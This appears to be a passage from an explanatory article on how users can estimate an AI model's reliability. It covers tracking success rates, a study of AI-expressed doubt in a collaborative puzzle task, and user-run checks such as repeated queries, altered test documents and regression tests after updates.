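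A user's record of an assistant's performance is accurate only if the results are judged correctly. In the game, a moderator judged every answer. Suppose instead that the user in the three-task example notices only half of the assistant's errors and records the rest as successes. The record will settle at 65%, 80% and 95% instead of 30%, 60% and 90%. All three figures are above 50%, so the user will hand over all three tasks and succeed 60% of the time, the same as if they had kept no separate records. Percentages based on only a few attempts can also mislead.

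### Having the assistant express doubt

An assistant can also signal doubt about a particular answer, which could help users who miss errors or who apply one estimate of its reliability to every answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI selects and places it. They had 210 people judge recorded moves by GPT-4.1 from the point of view of the person giving the instructions. About 36% of the moves were right.

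One group saw the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. Two more groups saw the description with doubt expressed on some moves. For one, the researchers used the correct answers to add doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, doubt appeared when the model's reported uncertainty was high. A final group saw the original messages and the board.

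| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt placed by the researchers | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt placed by the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

The precise description helped by giving people something to check. Well-placed doubt helped further, almost as much as seeing the board. But the researchers needed the correct answers to decide where to express doubt, and an assistant that had those answers would not make the mistakes. When the doubt was based on the model's own uncertainty, people accepted fewer right moves. They also accepted fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but that difference was not significant.

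The model's uncertainty markings were nearly uninformative. Of the 42 moves it marked as uncertain, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. By Bayes' rule, a person who gave a move an 82% chance of being right should have lowered that to about 78% after seeing it marked as uncertain. Correct moves that the model marked as uncertain received an average rating of 59%, compared with 82% among people who saw only the description. Participants could not know how poor the signal was, so they may have reacted sensibly to markings they took to be reliable.

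False alarms matter more when an assistant is usually right. If people's acceptance rates for right and wrong moves stayed the same but the AI were right 90% of the time, they would judge about 75% of moves correctly with the description alone and 59% with the model's uncertainty added.

Poelitz and colleagues also found that the models' reported uncertainty was least helpful in tasks with similar-looking pieces. Vague instructions made the models report more uncertainty, but adding similar-looking pieces hardly changed it, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, because the models tended to settle confidently on the wrong piece. In such cases, a user who assumes that low reported uncertainty means a correct answer would be badly misled.

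### What users can do alone

Users can gather this information themselves, probably most usefully by keeping separate estimates for a few kinds of task. Suppose the user in the three-task example doesn't know any of the rates and starts from a flat prior for each. They check some answers of each kind, then hand over the kinds where most of the answers were right. One check per kind gives an expected success rate of 62%, three give almost 64%, and five give just over 64%, compared with 67% for perfect knowledge, so the first few checks of each kind help far more than later ones. A user who makes five checks of each kind but pools all 15 will usually learn only that the assistant is right more than half the time, and hand over everything.

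Repeating a task shows how much the assistant varies between runs, and can reveal errors even when the user doesn't know the right answer. If a question has only one right answer, at least one of two different replies must be wrong, so the assistant's error rate must be at least half the share of pairs that disagree. For example, a lawyer who asks twice for the notice period in each of 20 leases, and gets different answers for four of them, knows without reading the leases that at least four of the 40 answers, or 10%, are wrong. Matching answers prove much less, because the assistant may make the same mistake both times.

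To find consistent errors, the user can change one detail that ought to change the answer. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is an even chance that the assistant ignores handwritten amendments. The assistant would do equally well on leases without amendments either way, so they can't settle the question. The lawyer could instead take a familiar lease and add a handwritten amendment that changes the notice period from three months to six. If the assistant would get this right 95% of the time when it takes account of amendments and 5% when it doesn't, a wrong answer should raise the lawyer's estimate that it ignores them from 50% to 95%, and a right answer should lower it to 5%. The user can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the tenant's name, to test whether the assistant responds to details it should ignore.

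A user can keep a handful of these tests, with known answers, and rerun them after an update or an unexpected run of failures. If an update has cut the success rate on one kind of task from 95% to 60%, five tests have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure, but that chance is still 23% if the success rate hasn't changed. One failure is therefore a reason to run more tests before deciding whether to stop using the assistant for that kind of task.
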